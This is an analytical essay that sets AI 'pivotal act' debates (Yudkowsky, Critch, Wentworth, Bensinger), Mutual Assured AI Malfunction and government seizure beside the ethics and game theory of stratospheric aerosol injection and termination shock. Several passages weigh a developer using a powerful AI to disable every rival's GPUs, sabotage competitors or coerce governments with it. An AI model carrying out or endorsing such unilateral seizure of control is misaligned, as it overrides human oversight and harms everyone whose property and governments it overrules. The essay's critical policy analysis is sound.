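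The final step needs an AI that will do what its developers want while it has the power to kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless engineers actively keep it stable, and its developers would have to get it right on the first attempt. He would accept a system that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That gamble would be appalling unless the alternative was almost certain extinction, which he thinks it is. But a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he later wrote with Nate Soares, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions.

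In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky argued for a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that developers use to train and run frontier AI. He still thinks that shutting down one company or one country's data centres would not change where the world is heading, but he now wants governments to act together. The essay opens with P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force, but he distinguishes between two kinds of violence.

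So the claims about spread, restraint and weak systems don't by themselves support unilateral action. If they are true, somebody has to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, but it doesn't have to be the first developer able to build it.

### The emergency argument for stratospheric aerosol injection

Paul Crutzen, whose 2006 essay revived interest in SAI, thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but he turned to SAI because governments were not doing it. Global emissions rose by almost 30 per cent between 1990 and 2005, and Crutzen called the hope of decisive action "a pious wish".

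Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs this reasoning as the "Arm the Future" argument. Emissions cuts would be best, but there has been little progress and little reason to expect more. So in fifty years or so, people may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so they should choose it. Geoengineering will be an option only if scientists have done the research by then, so the research should start now.

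Many people find this argument irresistible. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider recalled that a National Academy of Sciences panel set aside its doubts in 1992 because of much the same argument. Clive Hamilton's *Ethical anxieties about geoengineering* (2012) separates the emergency argument from the case for using SAI to buy time until emissions cuts become cheaper. Both treat SAI as a necessary evil, but the emergency argument calls for keeping it in reserve, while the case for buying time calls for using it as soon as it is ready. Burning all the world's GPUs would combine the two, since it would be an emergency measure whose only benefit was time.

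Gardiner thinks that preparing for the emergency could help to bring it about, because politicians who expect SAI to be available may put off cutting emissions.

He also doubts that research on SAI is the best way to help those who will face the emergency. Governments could instead fund cheap clean energy on the scale of the Manhattan Project, stockpile solar panels for a crash programme, or set up an international scheme to help climate refugees. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without asking how it got there, but someone who only expects children to fall in can build a wall around the pond.

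The generation preparing geoengineering is also causing the emergency. Gardiner argues that people who endanger others through their own moral failure owe them more than an unpleasant way out. They should help find better alternatives, and pay compensation if those are costly or harmful. Gardiner imagines a family that expects climate change to cause global chaos and so takes its children out of school to train them in combat. Fighting might well be better than starving, but the family is using that as a reason to prepare for chaos it could be helping to prevent.

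Some people also argue that desperate countries would be justified in geoengineering, and that rich countries should therefore help them by doing the research. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) rejects two versions of this argument and adds that asking only whether the desperate would be justified leaves out much of the ethics.

Even a defensible choice may morally harm the person who makes it. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children to save. Gardiner takes seriously the view that the choice marred her life even though she made no moral mistake. He thinks a decision to geoengineer could similarly mar the people who make it, and that putting others in such a position may be a special kind of wrong.

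Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argues more narrowly that if people must choose between an environmental catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. Freiman argues that nobody can reasonably dismiss geoengineering as unthinkable without knowing the risk of doing without it. Geoengineering could do unforeseen long-term harm, but so could the warming it was meant to prevent. Freiman also borrows an example from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which someone breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. The break-in is permissible, but the person owes the owner compensation. Similarly, countries that benefited from SAI might have to compensate those it harmed.

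The people who prepare for the emergency may not be to blame for it. Freiman describes someone who campaigns for better climate policies, foresees that the campaign may fail, and researches geoengineering as a backup. The prospect of SAI could slow emissions cuts, but it could also speed them up, because countries with less to fear from warming might cut emissions to stop a desperate neighbour from acting alone. Freiman doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger.

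Svoboda's *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* considers the objection that SAI might be wrong even if it were the best option in an emergency. Accepting this objection means believing in genuine moral dilemmas, where every available choice is wrong, and many philosophers do not. The objection could also leave people without guidance just when they needed it. The agent-regret in Svoboda's title is a less drastic idea. It is the regret that people can reasonably feel about harm they caused without being at fault.

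Freiman and Svoboda make the stronger argument about what to do once the emergency arrives. If every option is bad, it is hard to see why people should choose a worse one. But much of Gardiner's case concerns people who could still avoid that position, and Freiman's conditional does not apply to them.

### Who causes the emergency

Crutzen and Yudkowsky both argue that the best remedy would be for everyone to stop doing something dangerous, but that they are unlikely to stop in time. In their argument, catastrophe will then follow unless somebody takes a drastic step that would normally be wrong, so somebody should be ready to take it. Crutzen uses this argument to call only for research, while Yudkowsky used it in 2022 to call for the step itself, which needs stronger support.

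Gardiner doesn't discuss AI, but his point about responsibility applies even more directly to it. A scientist who studies sulfate particles adds almost nothing to global warming, and the research could make an emergency more likely only by giving politicians an excuse not to cut emissions. But a developer who wants to be first with an AI capable of a pivotal act has to build the kind of system that creates the emergency. If, as Yudkowsky expects, other developers catch up soon afterwards, then the faster the leader moves, the less time everyone has for alignment research or diplomacy.

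The developer can answer that somebody else would have built the system anyway. The forecast for Anthropic's delay lends this some support by suggesting that one company's rushing doesn't bring the danger much closer either. But every leading company can say the same, and together they create the emergency that each hopes to survive. The AI counterparts of Freiman's blameless researcher are people who study pivotal acts without training frontier models, but they would have no system to carry one out with.

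### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Critch's two 2022 essays are largely about what happens before anyone acts. Suppose an institution plans to use powerful AI to shut down every rival project. It might hack their computers, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, run media campaigns against them, or threaten them until they gave up. It would need to hire people willing to do these things, or at least to tolerate them.

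Critch expects such people to distrust other institutions, which would then be reluctant to work with them. They would also distrust one another as the team grew and newcomers questioned the plan. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that a chief executive would have reason to worry about employees slipping out with a thumb drive and using the AI against the company to serve their own idea of the greater good. If the project did obtain a powerful system, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could interfere, and might do something rash that made a catastrophe more likely. The plan would also frighten rivals.

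An institution would suffer most of these harms even if it never got the chance to act. Critch supports the predictions by reasoning about how people behave in organisations and gives no examples. He was relieved that no successful AI company seemed to have such a plan, but this means nobody has seen how one would turn out.

Critch also thinks the argument for a pivotal act contains a mistake. He agrees that badly aligned AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group with safe AI leaves the others alone, one of them will probably build unsafe AI. But he would say that "the world", not "the group", allows the other projects to continue, so it doesn't follow that the group must stop them. Long before a group has AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, it will probably have built other things that influential outsiders had thought impossible. It can show these to the outsiders,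 who can help bring in regulation.

Critch still wants humanity to change course, but would rather it did so through a pivotal process, which he thinks would be safer and more practical than a pivotal act. The institutions involved could change the world piece by piece. No single group would alarm everyone else by planning to transform the world, and no company would have to recruit people willing to sabotage its competitors. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult, and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

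### Wentworth's and Bensinger's replies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Critch had listed the problems with planning a pivotal act without comparing it to the alternative. Such planning may well create enemies, Wentworth argued, but the important question is which approach would reduce the chance of extinction more. He thinks that aiming for a unilateral act makes success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions.

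Wentworth's evidence about the cooperative route comes from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas for controlling it and had seen frightening demonstrations of what it could do, yet the world did not ban it. AI should be harder to control, because its worst problems, unlike a plague, may be hard to notice, and because there is far more money in it.

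This is a good reason to doubt that demonstrations will be enough, but it is only one case. Governments might react more strongly to an AI that could overthrow them than to a virus that mainly threatened individuals, although Covid-19 severely strained both the American and Chinese governments. The history of SAI is more encouraging, because its opponents held back outdoor experiments without needing a treaty, though they faced few commercial interests.

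Acting alone has its own problems, which make "several orders of magnitude" hard to believe. One critic asked what a developer would do the day after melting all the GPUs, when every government would treat the developer as an enemy and chipmakers would start rebuilding. Defenders of pivotal acts suggested preventing this with mass persuasion, or with GPU-destroying machines that were almost impossible to eradicate. An AI that could win over or hold off every government would have to be extremely capable and extremely well aligned. Developers who could build one would already have solved much of the problem that a pivotal act is supposed to give them time to solve.

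Another defence used the example of a harmless virus that would make everyone immune to all other viruses. Getting official approval to release it might take decades, and people would keep dying in the meantime. The example stipulates that the virus works exactly as intended, and many readers will feel that releasing it would be right. Nobody could be so sure about an AI carrying out a pivotal act, or about the regional effects of SAI.

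Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, distinguished two meanings of "safer". A course of action can be less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that the tests themselves would harm someone, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act won't destroy the world with one, but a careless project may then destroy it. For the same reason, Bensinger worries about extra layers of approval that would slow careful projects when they have little time.

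Like Freiman, Bensinger argues that the harm from doing nothing counts too. That is right, but a developer needs more than that to decide whether to act. Most developers probably think of themselves as the careful ones, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust the most confident of them.

Bensinger also objects to treating pivotal acts as villainous. He argues that even people who see only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need one should want open discussion of the idea, so that nobody has to improvise at the last minute. This is more compatible with Critch's view than it sounds, because Critch mainly objects to institutions that intend to carry out a pivotal act, and outsiders can study pivotal acts without intending to carry one out.

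One participant in the debate suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who happened to gain the ability should probably use it. This would avoid building an organisation around sabotage. But if developers openly accepted the rule, their rivals would have reason to worry about whichever developer was in the lead.

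### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree mostly about probabilities that nobody can measure. Bensinger estimated that if humanity survives, there is a 2 to 5 per cent chance that it will be through a pivotal process. One of his opponents gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

A simple model shows how much depends on such guesses. Let c be the chance that cooperation succeeds if nobody plans a pivotal act, and d the lower chance if somebody does, because of the distrust that Critch describes. Let u be the chance that a pivotal act works after cooperation has failed. With the plan, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is d + (1 − d)u. This is higher than c only if

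u > (c − d) / (1 − d)

Suppose that planning a pivotal act halves the chance of cooperation. If that chance falls from 10 to 5 per cent, the act needs slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of working for the plan to be worthwhile. If it falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the act needs a 43 per cent chance. Wentworth's case is therefore strong only if cooperation was almost hopeless to begin with. The model also makes the plan look better by assuming that the team waits until cooperation has failed, whereas Critch expects the team to act too soon.

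The moves by governments and developers in 2026 are weak evidence that cooperation is possible. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading developer will accept some loss for safety, but the delay was brief and Anthropic acted alone. In November, the US government and American AI companies moved to cut off Chinese developers' access to chips, which shows that states will try to control the hardware that Yudkowsky's treaty would restrict. However, they were trying to protect America's lead, so China may be less willing to trust an American proposal, and the United States may see less need for a treaty.

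There may be more interest in AI governance in China than sceptics assume. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a June newsletter, directs readers to a memo by Joe Rogero on promising signals there. MIRI wants an international halt, so it has a motive to find such signals, and they fall well short of commitments. None of these moves binds a government to limit its own developers in return for limits on another country's.

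Governments can also break treaties. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention by running a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff from 1975 until the early 1990s. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still tested a bomb, but not until 21 years later. A delay that long in AI could give alignment researchers much of the time that a pivotal act is meant to provide, though a treaty on chips would do less to slow improvements in algorithms.

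The best evidence for the cooperative approach would be an agreement that required the leaders in AI to give something up. For example, the United States and China might let each other inspect their data centres, or the leading companies might all delay the same stage of training. If a serious and well-documented AI accident changed no government's policy, that would be strong evidence against Critch's approach, which depends on outsiders responding to what they see. But even if cooperation looked hopeless, a developer would still need good evidence that its AI could carry out a pivotal act without causing the catastrophe the act was meant to prevent.

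## How rivals respond to the act and to the plan

Even an actor with good evidence that its plan would work has to consider how opponents might respond. Governments that objected to SAI could impose sanctions or attack the aircraft, and they might one day be able to cancel the cooling. An AI developer's rivals could sabotage its project or try to overtake it, and they would have reason to do so long before any pivotal act.

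### Cancelling another country's cooling

*Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) divides counter-geoengineering into neutralising and countervailing forms. Neutralising means removing the reflective particles or making them inert. Countervailing means leaving them in place and adding something that warms the planet.

Aircraft might neutralise sulfate by spreading a base that reacts with it, but this would help only if the resulting salt reflected less sunlight or fell out of the air sooner. A rival could also try to make the particles clump together so that they sink faster, which could work on any stratospheric aerosol. It might be easier to follow the aircraft releasing the aerosol and treat the plume while it is still concentrated.

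Strong greenhouse gases are the obvious warming agents, but many last too long. Sulphur hexafluoride stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years, so a country that released it to prevail in a dispute over SAI would keep warming the planet long after the dispute ended. Difluoromethane lasts about five years. Engineered particles with a very thin metal coating could let sunlight in while trapping heat, and their designers could partly control how long they stayed up. No country has any of these capabilities yet.

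A threat to counteract the cooling from stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would be credible only if the method cost less than the harm the objecting country expected from SAI, had tolerable side effects and wore off about as quickly as the cooling did. To be deterred, the other government would also have to know that the capability existed.

Parker and colleagues think the threat of counter-geoengineering could help deter a superpower from deploying SAI. Persuasion and sanctions might not stop a superpower, and shooting down its aircraft could start a major war. Counter-geoengineering would act on the climate without attacking the other country's people or equipment. A state that could credibly threaten it would have a veto over SAI, and might use that veto to demand that the other country cut its emissions first.

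The same veto would let one government block a programme that nearly every other country wanted, perhaps during a climate emergency. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) considers Russia as a possible objector, because warming has lengthened the growing season in some northern regions. One government might also keep adding cooling while another kept adding warming, each hoping the other would give up first. Parker and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that this would happen slowly. A single flight has no measurable effect on the climate, so governments could negotiate for months or years, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes.

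### A two-country example

Parker and colleagues also describe a simple game in which one country decides whether to start SAI, knowing that the other would cancel out its effects. The first country would end up worse off than if it had done nothing, so it never starts. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, reach a less reassuring result by letting both countries decide simultaneously and choose how much to do.

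In their model, country i wants the global temperature to change by Tᵢ, and the actual change is T. Its own contribution is gᵢ, which is negative for cooling and positive for warming, and T is the sum of the two contributions. The country's loss is

(b/2)(Tᵢ − T)² + (c/2)gᵢ²

The first term is the harm from the wrong temperature, and the second is the cost of the country's own intervention. Each country does best by closing a fraction b/(b + c) of the gap the other country leaves.

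Suppose b is 2 and c is 1, close to the ratio Heyen and colleagues estimate from economic data. Each country then closes two-thirds of the gap. A hot country wants the world 2.5°C cooler, and a cold country wants it 0.5°C warmer.

If nobody can counter SAI, the hot country cools the planet by 1.67°C. The world is now 2.17°C cooler than the cold country would like. Once it can counter, it adds 1.44°C of warming. The hot country responds by raising its cooling to 2.63°C, the cold country raises its warming to 2.09°C, and so on. They stop when the hot country is cooling by 3.4°C and the cold country is warming by 2.6°C, because going further would cost each of them more than it gained. (In the model they jump straight to these numbers, but taking turns shows where the numbers come from.)

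| Outcome | Hot country's contribution | Cold country's contribution | Net change | Hot country's loss | Cold country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot country acts, no countering possible | −1.67°C | 0 | −1.67°C | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| Clash | −3.40°C | +2.60°C | −0.80°C | 8.67 | 5.07 |
| Joint cooling by treaty | −0.44°C | −0.44°C | −0.89°C | 2.69 | 2.03 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

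The clash produces almost the same temperature as the joint treaty, but the total loss is roughly three times as large because the two countries spend so much undoing each other's work. Even the cold country is worse off than when it had no way to respond.

The prospect of a clash can still make an agreement more attractive. Without counter-geoengineering, the hot country has no reason to sign a treaty, since it loses only 2.08 by acting alone. With counter-geoengineering, the alternative to an agreement is a loss of 8.67, so either treaty looks attractive. But the hot country prefers joint cooling and the cold country prefers a moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the moratorium prevails in such disagreements, because doing nothing is the natural default. In this example, the two countries' combined loss under a moratorium is about the same as when the hot country acts alone. Joint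 cooling would give them the smallest combined loss of the four outcomes. The case for counter-geoengineering therefore depends heavily on which treaty prevails, which the model settles by assumption.

The result also depends on how far apart the two countries' preferred temperatures are. Suppose the other numbers stay the same, including the average wish for 1°C of cooling. If the preferred temperatures are less than 0.4°C apart, both countries cool and neither wants to counter. Between 0.4°C and just under 1°C they clash, because the cold country would rather do a little warming than share the cost of a treaty. From there to about 1.8°C they agree on joint cooling, and beyond that they agree on a moratorium.

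So large clashes don't happen in the example if the countries can negotiate. They become more plausible when intervention is expensive relative to its benefits, or when countering costs far more or far less than cooling. Heyen and colleagues find a similar pattern with seven countries, although the keenest country may then form a treaty with only some of the others.

But the model also assumes that each government knows exactly what the other wants, and that neither can pay the other to compromise. Agreement would be easier if they could make such payments, and probably harder if they were unsure what the other wanted, because a government that doubts its opponent's resolve has a reason to test it.

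### Governments that don't care about the temperature

Both games assume that governments use SAI because they want a particular climate. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026) argues that researchers should start from rivalry instead. A British security think tank has suggested that Russia might use SAI disruptively, for political reasons unrelated to the climate.

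A government that wanted to cause disruption might spray in only one hemisphere, and the threat of a damaging clash might not deter it. An oil exporter might want SAI as an excuse to keep drilling. A rival that offered to lift its veto in return for emissions cuts would then be demanding what the exporter wanted to avoid.

Möller and Young dispute the usual argument that nobody would use SAI as a weapon because it would harm the user too. They reply that nuclear states regularly threaten to do things that would devastate themselves, and have come close to doing them by accident. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to report what looked like five incoming American missiles, and the signal turned out to be sunlight reflecting off clouds. The nuclear record is good evidence that governments will make self-destructive threats, but weaker evidence that they would carry out a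 self-destructive SAI programme, which would take years of deliberate flying and couldn't start because of one false alarm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI strategists already think about rivalry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers how states that fear one another would respond if one of them seemed close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that they would end up in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

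Rivals would have two reasons to oppose the leading state's AI project. If that state kept control of its AI, it might develop weapons that could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger, including the state's own allies.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The term doesn't cover ordinary AI-assisted research. They worry that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could overcome.

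Rival states would escalate gradually, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, moving on to open cyberattacks, and threatening physical attacks on data centres if those failed. The early steps are meant to warn the state under pressure and give it a chance to stop or negotiate.

For this to work, states need to see enough of one another's projects to recognise a recursion. If they see too little, they may miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. At first, they would get this information by spying. Later, they could agree to let others inspect their data centres and check where their chips are. The projects also have to remain vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, and they advise states not to protect them in ways that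 rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

A pivotal act that shut down every other developer would be the kind of move MAIM is supposed to prevent. The developer might want only to avert extinction, but rivals couldn't rely on that. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

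### Objections to MAIM

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. They doubt that it would deter much, because a government that gave in would lose its AI programme, and it would lose about the same if it carried on and its rivals sabotaged it.

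Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. This holds if the target is bidding for dominance, but a country with a commercial lead would deny it, and might be telling the truth. Their answer about deterrence is better. A state that refuses to stop will have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows the project down, and other states can infer something about its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. But this is a significant concession, because it makes MAIM partly a way to delay a determined state rather than deter it.

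Peter Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, he and Oscar Delaney argue that retaliation under MAIM would be unreliable and that victims might not know who had attacked them. The reply is that sabotage can work without reliable retaliation or a known attacker, because the owner of a project that keeps failing gains nothing from it, whoever is responsible. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether any state could get a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. The answer depends on how much recursive self-improvement could widen a small gap.

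Whether rivals can respond also depends on how fast a recursion would be. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that it might take only days or weeks, leaving them no time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier warning sign if necessary. An earlier sign would give rivals more time, but it would also mean forbidding more ordinary research, so fewer governments would accept it.

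Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to follow one another's progress than the MAIM proposal allows for. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM. This is fair if states would sabotage each other anyway, but less convincing if an accepted doctrine of sabotage makes states readier to act on bad information.

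The dilemma about protection may be the hardest to escape. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore needs projects that states can easily disrupt. But a laboratory that a foreign government can easily break into may also be easy for thieves to break into, and a stolen model could cause a catastrophe.

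### Alternatives to mutual sabotage

Some RAND researchers recommend resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

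The disagreement is over what happens to the country that finishes second. If it can recover, resilience gives it a reason not to panic and gives its rival less reason to attack. If the first country to build superintelligence wins everything, the runner-up benefits little from well-protected data centres and is much more tempted to stop the leader.

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would put most of the world's frontier computing power in a few remote sites under an international organisation. The organisation could cut off a member that misused its AI. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could together switch off the computers, even against the organisation's wishes. As a last resort, a powerful state could attack the sites. The aim is to keep any one country, or the organisation itself, from capturing the system.

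This would make a lone pivotal act much harder, but it requires the leading countries to hand over their main advantage before they can see whether the arrangement works. It also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need large, visible concentrations of chips. A minority could use the switch to stop a useful project as well as a dangerous one, as with Parker and colleagues' veto over SAI.

### When the reply is to speed up

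Speeding up their own AI development is easier for rivals than sabotage, because AI companies already want to move faster, and doing so breaks no law and doesn't risk a war. If a government or company believed that a rival meant to shut down its AI work within a few years, it would most likely try to build advanced AI before the rival did.

Counter-geoengineering is a poor guide to AI races because the risks that rival developers create don't cancel out. In the two-country example, the cold country's warming offsets most of the hot country's cooling, so 6°C of total effort changes the temperature by only 0.8°C. That is enormously wasteful and could have side effects, but it limits the temperature change. When two AI developers race, each spends less time on alignment, which raises the chance that at least one of them loses control. In *The Manhattan Trap*, described in the Washington Examiner's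 *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of war between great powers.

MAIM doesn't supply the missing counter-measure either. Sabotaging an AI project is more like shooting down spraying aircraft, which Parker and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition of counter-geoengineering. Sabotage stops the other side from acting and leaves nothing to adjust afterwards. The closest AI equivalent of counter-geoengineering would be some way to restore the chips or software that a pivotal act had disabled, and an AI strong enough to carry out the act might well prevent that too.

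A country that dislikes stratospheric aerosol injection can wait until the flights begin, see how they affect its climate, and still have time to bargain. The target of a pivotal act may be unable to respond afterwards, so rivals would have to respond to the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke other countries before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' systems.

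Critch's warning that a plan does harm even if nobody carries it out thus applies beyond mistrust between companies. A leading developer might face the consequences of such a plan without having one, because its rivals can see that it is ahead but can't see what it intends. Keeping a real plan secret would not solve this, and it would rule out bargaining, since rivals can't negotiate over an act that the developer denies preparing.

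A looming clash can also bring governments together, which is more hopeful. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to inspections and enforceable agreements. Similarly, the hot country in Heyen and colleagues' climate example signs a treaty to avoid an expensive fight. But the treaty gives that country about half the cooling it would have chosen alone. A developer that thinks one unsafe project is enough to kill everyone can't settle for stopping half of them. It would need an agreement that covered every dangerous project, including its own.

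### Seizure by the developer's own government

The nearest opponent of a private pivotal act would be the government of the country where the developer works. Suppose a company used its AI to disable every GPU in the world. It would destroy a vast amount of other people's property, and the police could arrest its staff that day. The government could then take over the AI and force the staff to use it for something else.

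People who defend pivotal acts admit they don't know how to avoid this in anything like the present world. One suggestion is for the head of a laboratory to form a small, isolated team or make an emergency pact with a friendly government such as Singapore's. But a small state would come under immense legal and diplomatic pressure, and larger ones would be tempted to seize the system. Defenders reply that attacking the AI's host would be unwise, because an AI able to find and melt every GPU could do the same to other things. That may be true, but a company that relies on this deterrent has gone from preventing a catastrophe to threatening governments with force, and it would have to maintain the threat for as long as they wanted the system.

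Government seizure matters much less for SAI than for AI. An aircraft fleet would need its government's approval from the start, and a government that confiscated one could use it for little besides spraying sulfur. A government that confiscated a very capable AI could use it for almost any purpose, including the dominance that other states fear. Rivals therefore can't judge a private AI project by its founders' intentions, however good, because the founders may not end up controlling the AI. A government that learned of the plan in advance could even seize the AI before the company had used it.

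## Whether the act can be undone or stopped

A government that seized a fleet of spraying aircraft or an AI project would have to deal with whatever the owner had already started. Even if halting the activity were easy, its effects might persist, returning the world to its earlier state might be impossible, and stopping might create a new danger.

### How the cooling fades

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is easy to halt, because the aircraft only have to stay on the ground. The particles they have already released then fall out of the stratosphere over the next year or two. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use an average lifetime of about one year, based on the haze from large volcanic eruptions. The share of particles left after t years is then

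e^(−t)

which is 92 per cent after a month, 37 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after two.

Temperature responds more slowly, because the oceans take a long time to warm. Parker and Irvine cite modelling in which a sudden change in the Earth's energy balance produces about 7 per cent of its eventual warming within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. Combining these figures with the decay of the particles gives a rough timetable for a programme that was holding back 1°C of warming and stopped overnight:

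| Time since the last flight | Particles still in the stratosphere | Warming that has returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | Less than 0.01°C |
| 3 months | 78% | 0.02°C |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.1°C |
| 2 years | 14% | 0.2°C |
| 10 years | Almost none | 0.5°C |

Stopping the programme would leave the climate heading for a higher temperature than when the flights began, because greenhouse gases would have kept building up in the meantime. Tang and Kemp (2024) write in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* that nobody knows whether ecosystems would recover from an extreme or badly designed programme, even after the haze had gone.

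### Termination shock

SAI leaves the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. Once the haze has gone, they have their full effect, and warming that would have built up over decades arrives much faster, which would give people and ecosystems less time to adapt. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* says the danger arises if a large programme stops suddenly and doesn't restart within a year or two.

The size of the shock depends on how much warming the programme was offsetting. Parker and Irvine suggest a limit of an extra 0.2°C per decade, which is about the fastest warming expected in an optimistic scenario with deep emissions cuts. Since roughly half the offset warming returns in the first decade, a programme could offset about 0.4°C and still stop overnight without passing that limit. Horton and colleagues counted capable states using a scenario that offsets 1°C. Stopping that programme suddenly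 would warm the world by 0.5°C in ten years, well above the limit, on top of any warming from new emissions.

A government could ground the aircraft in a day, but to avoid the shock it would have to reduce the cooling slowly. At 0.2°C per decade, it would need fifty years to withdraw the 1°C of cooling that Horton and colleagues' scenario puts in place in about twenty.

### The case that countries could avoid it

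Parker and Irvine think people exaggerate the risk of termination shock because most studies simulate the worst case, in which a very large programme stops instantly and never resumes. They argue that in practice somebody would have at least several months to resume the flights before temperatures rose much.

To cause a termination shock, terrorists would have to disable hundreds of aircraft, probably based at many airfields, and then keep anyone else from replacing them. A cyberattack might disable the whole fleet at once but not a separate one, so another country with spare aircraft could take over. An economic collapse wouldn't make SAI unaffordable either. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run the programme. They calculate that the United States or China could lose 70 per cent of its output and still pay for SAI with less than 1 per cent of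 what remained. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent.

Politicians who opposed SAI would also have good reason not to stop it abruptly. Parker and Irvine compare them to people who campaigned against a nuclear power station near their homes. Once it was running, they might demand its closure, but few would want to close it by causing a meltdown. If several countries could maintain the cooling, an opponent would have to stop all of them.

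The same strength could trap countries that SAI was harming. If the powerful states wanted to continue, a poor country with worsening droughts might have no way to make them stop. Parker and Irvine concede that this lends some weight to the worry that the threat of termination shock would lock the world into SAI.

Their argument is also weaker for a country acting alone. They recommend that a few powerful countries run the programme by agreement, with spare capacity. A lone government might have the only suitable aircraft in the world, since nobody has any now and only a handful of countries could build them. If its fleet failed, other governments might be desperate to resume the flights, but they couldn't design and build several hundred aircraft in a few months. A unilateral programme would therefore be safe from termination shock only if somebody else, perhaps a rival, had already built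 a second fleet.

### When another catastrophe stops the flights

Tang and Kemp reply that whatever stopped the flights might also keep anyone from resuming them. They describe termination shock as a latent risk, meaning that it stays dormant unless some other catastrophe triggers it.

One example is a solar storm as severe as the Carrington Event of 1859. It could reach the Earth in less than a day and damage satellites, power grids and aircraft electronics in many countries at once. Spare aircraft on another continent might not work either, and governments trying to restore electricity might not give SAI priority. A nuclear war could be worse. Smoke would further cool a planet that SAI had already cooled, and as it cleared, the survivors would also face the returning heat.

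Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would resume SAI just because they could afford to. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of Covid-19 vaccine would have cost between $18 billion and $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production stayed far too low. This is a good answer to Parker and Irvine's figures, which show what countries could afford after a disaster but not what they would choose to fund.

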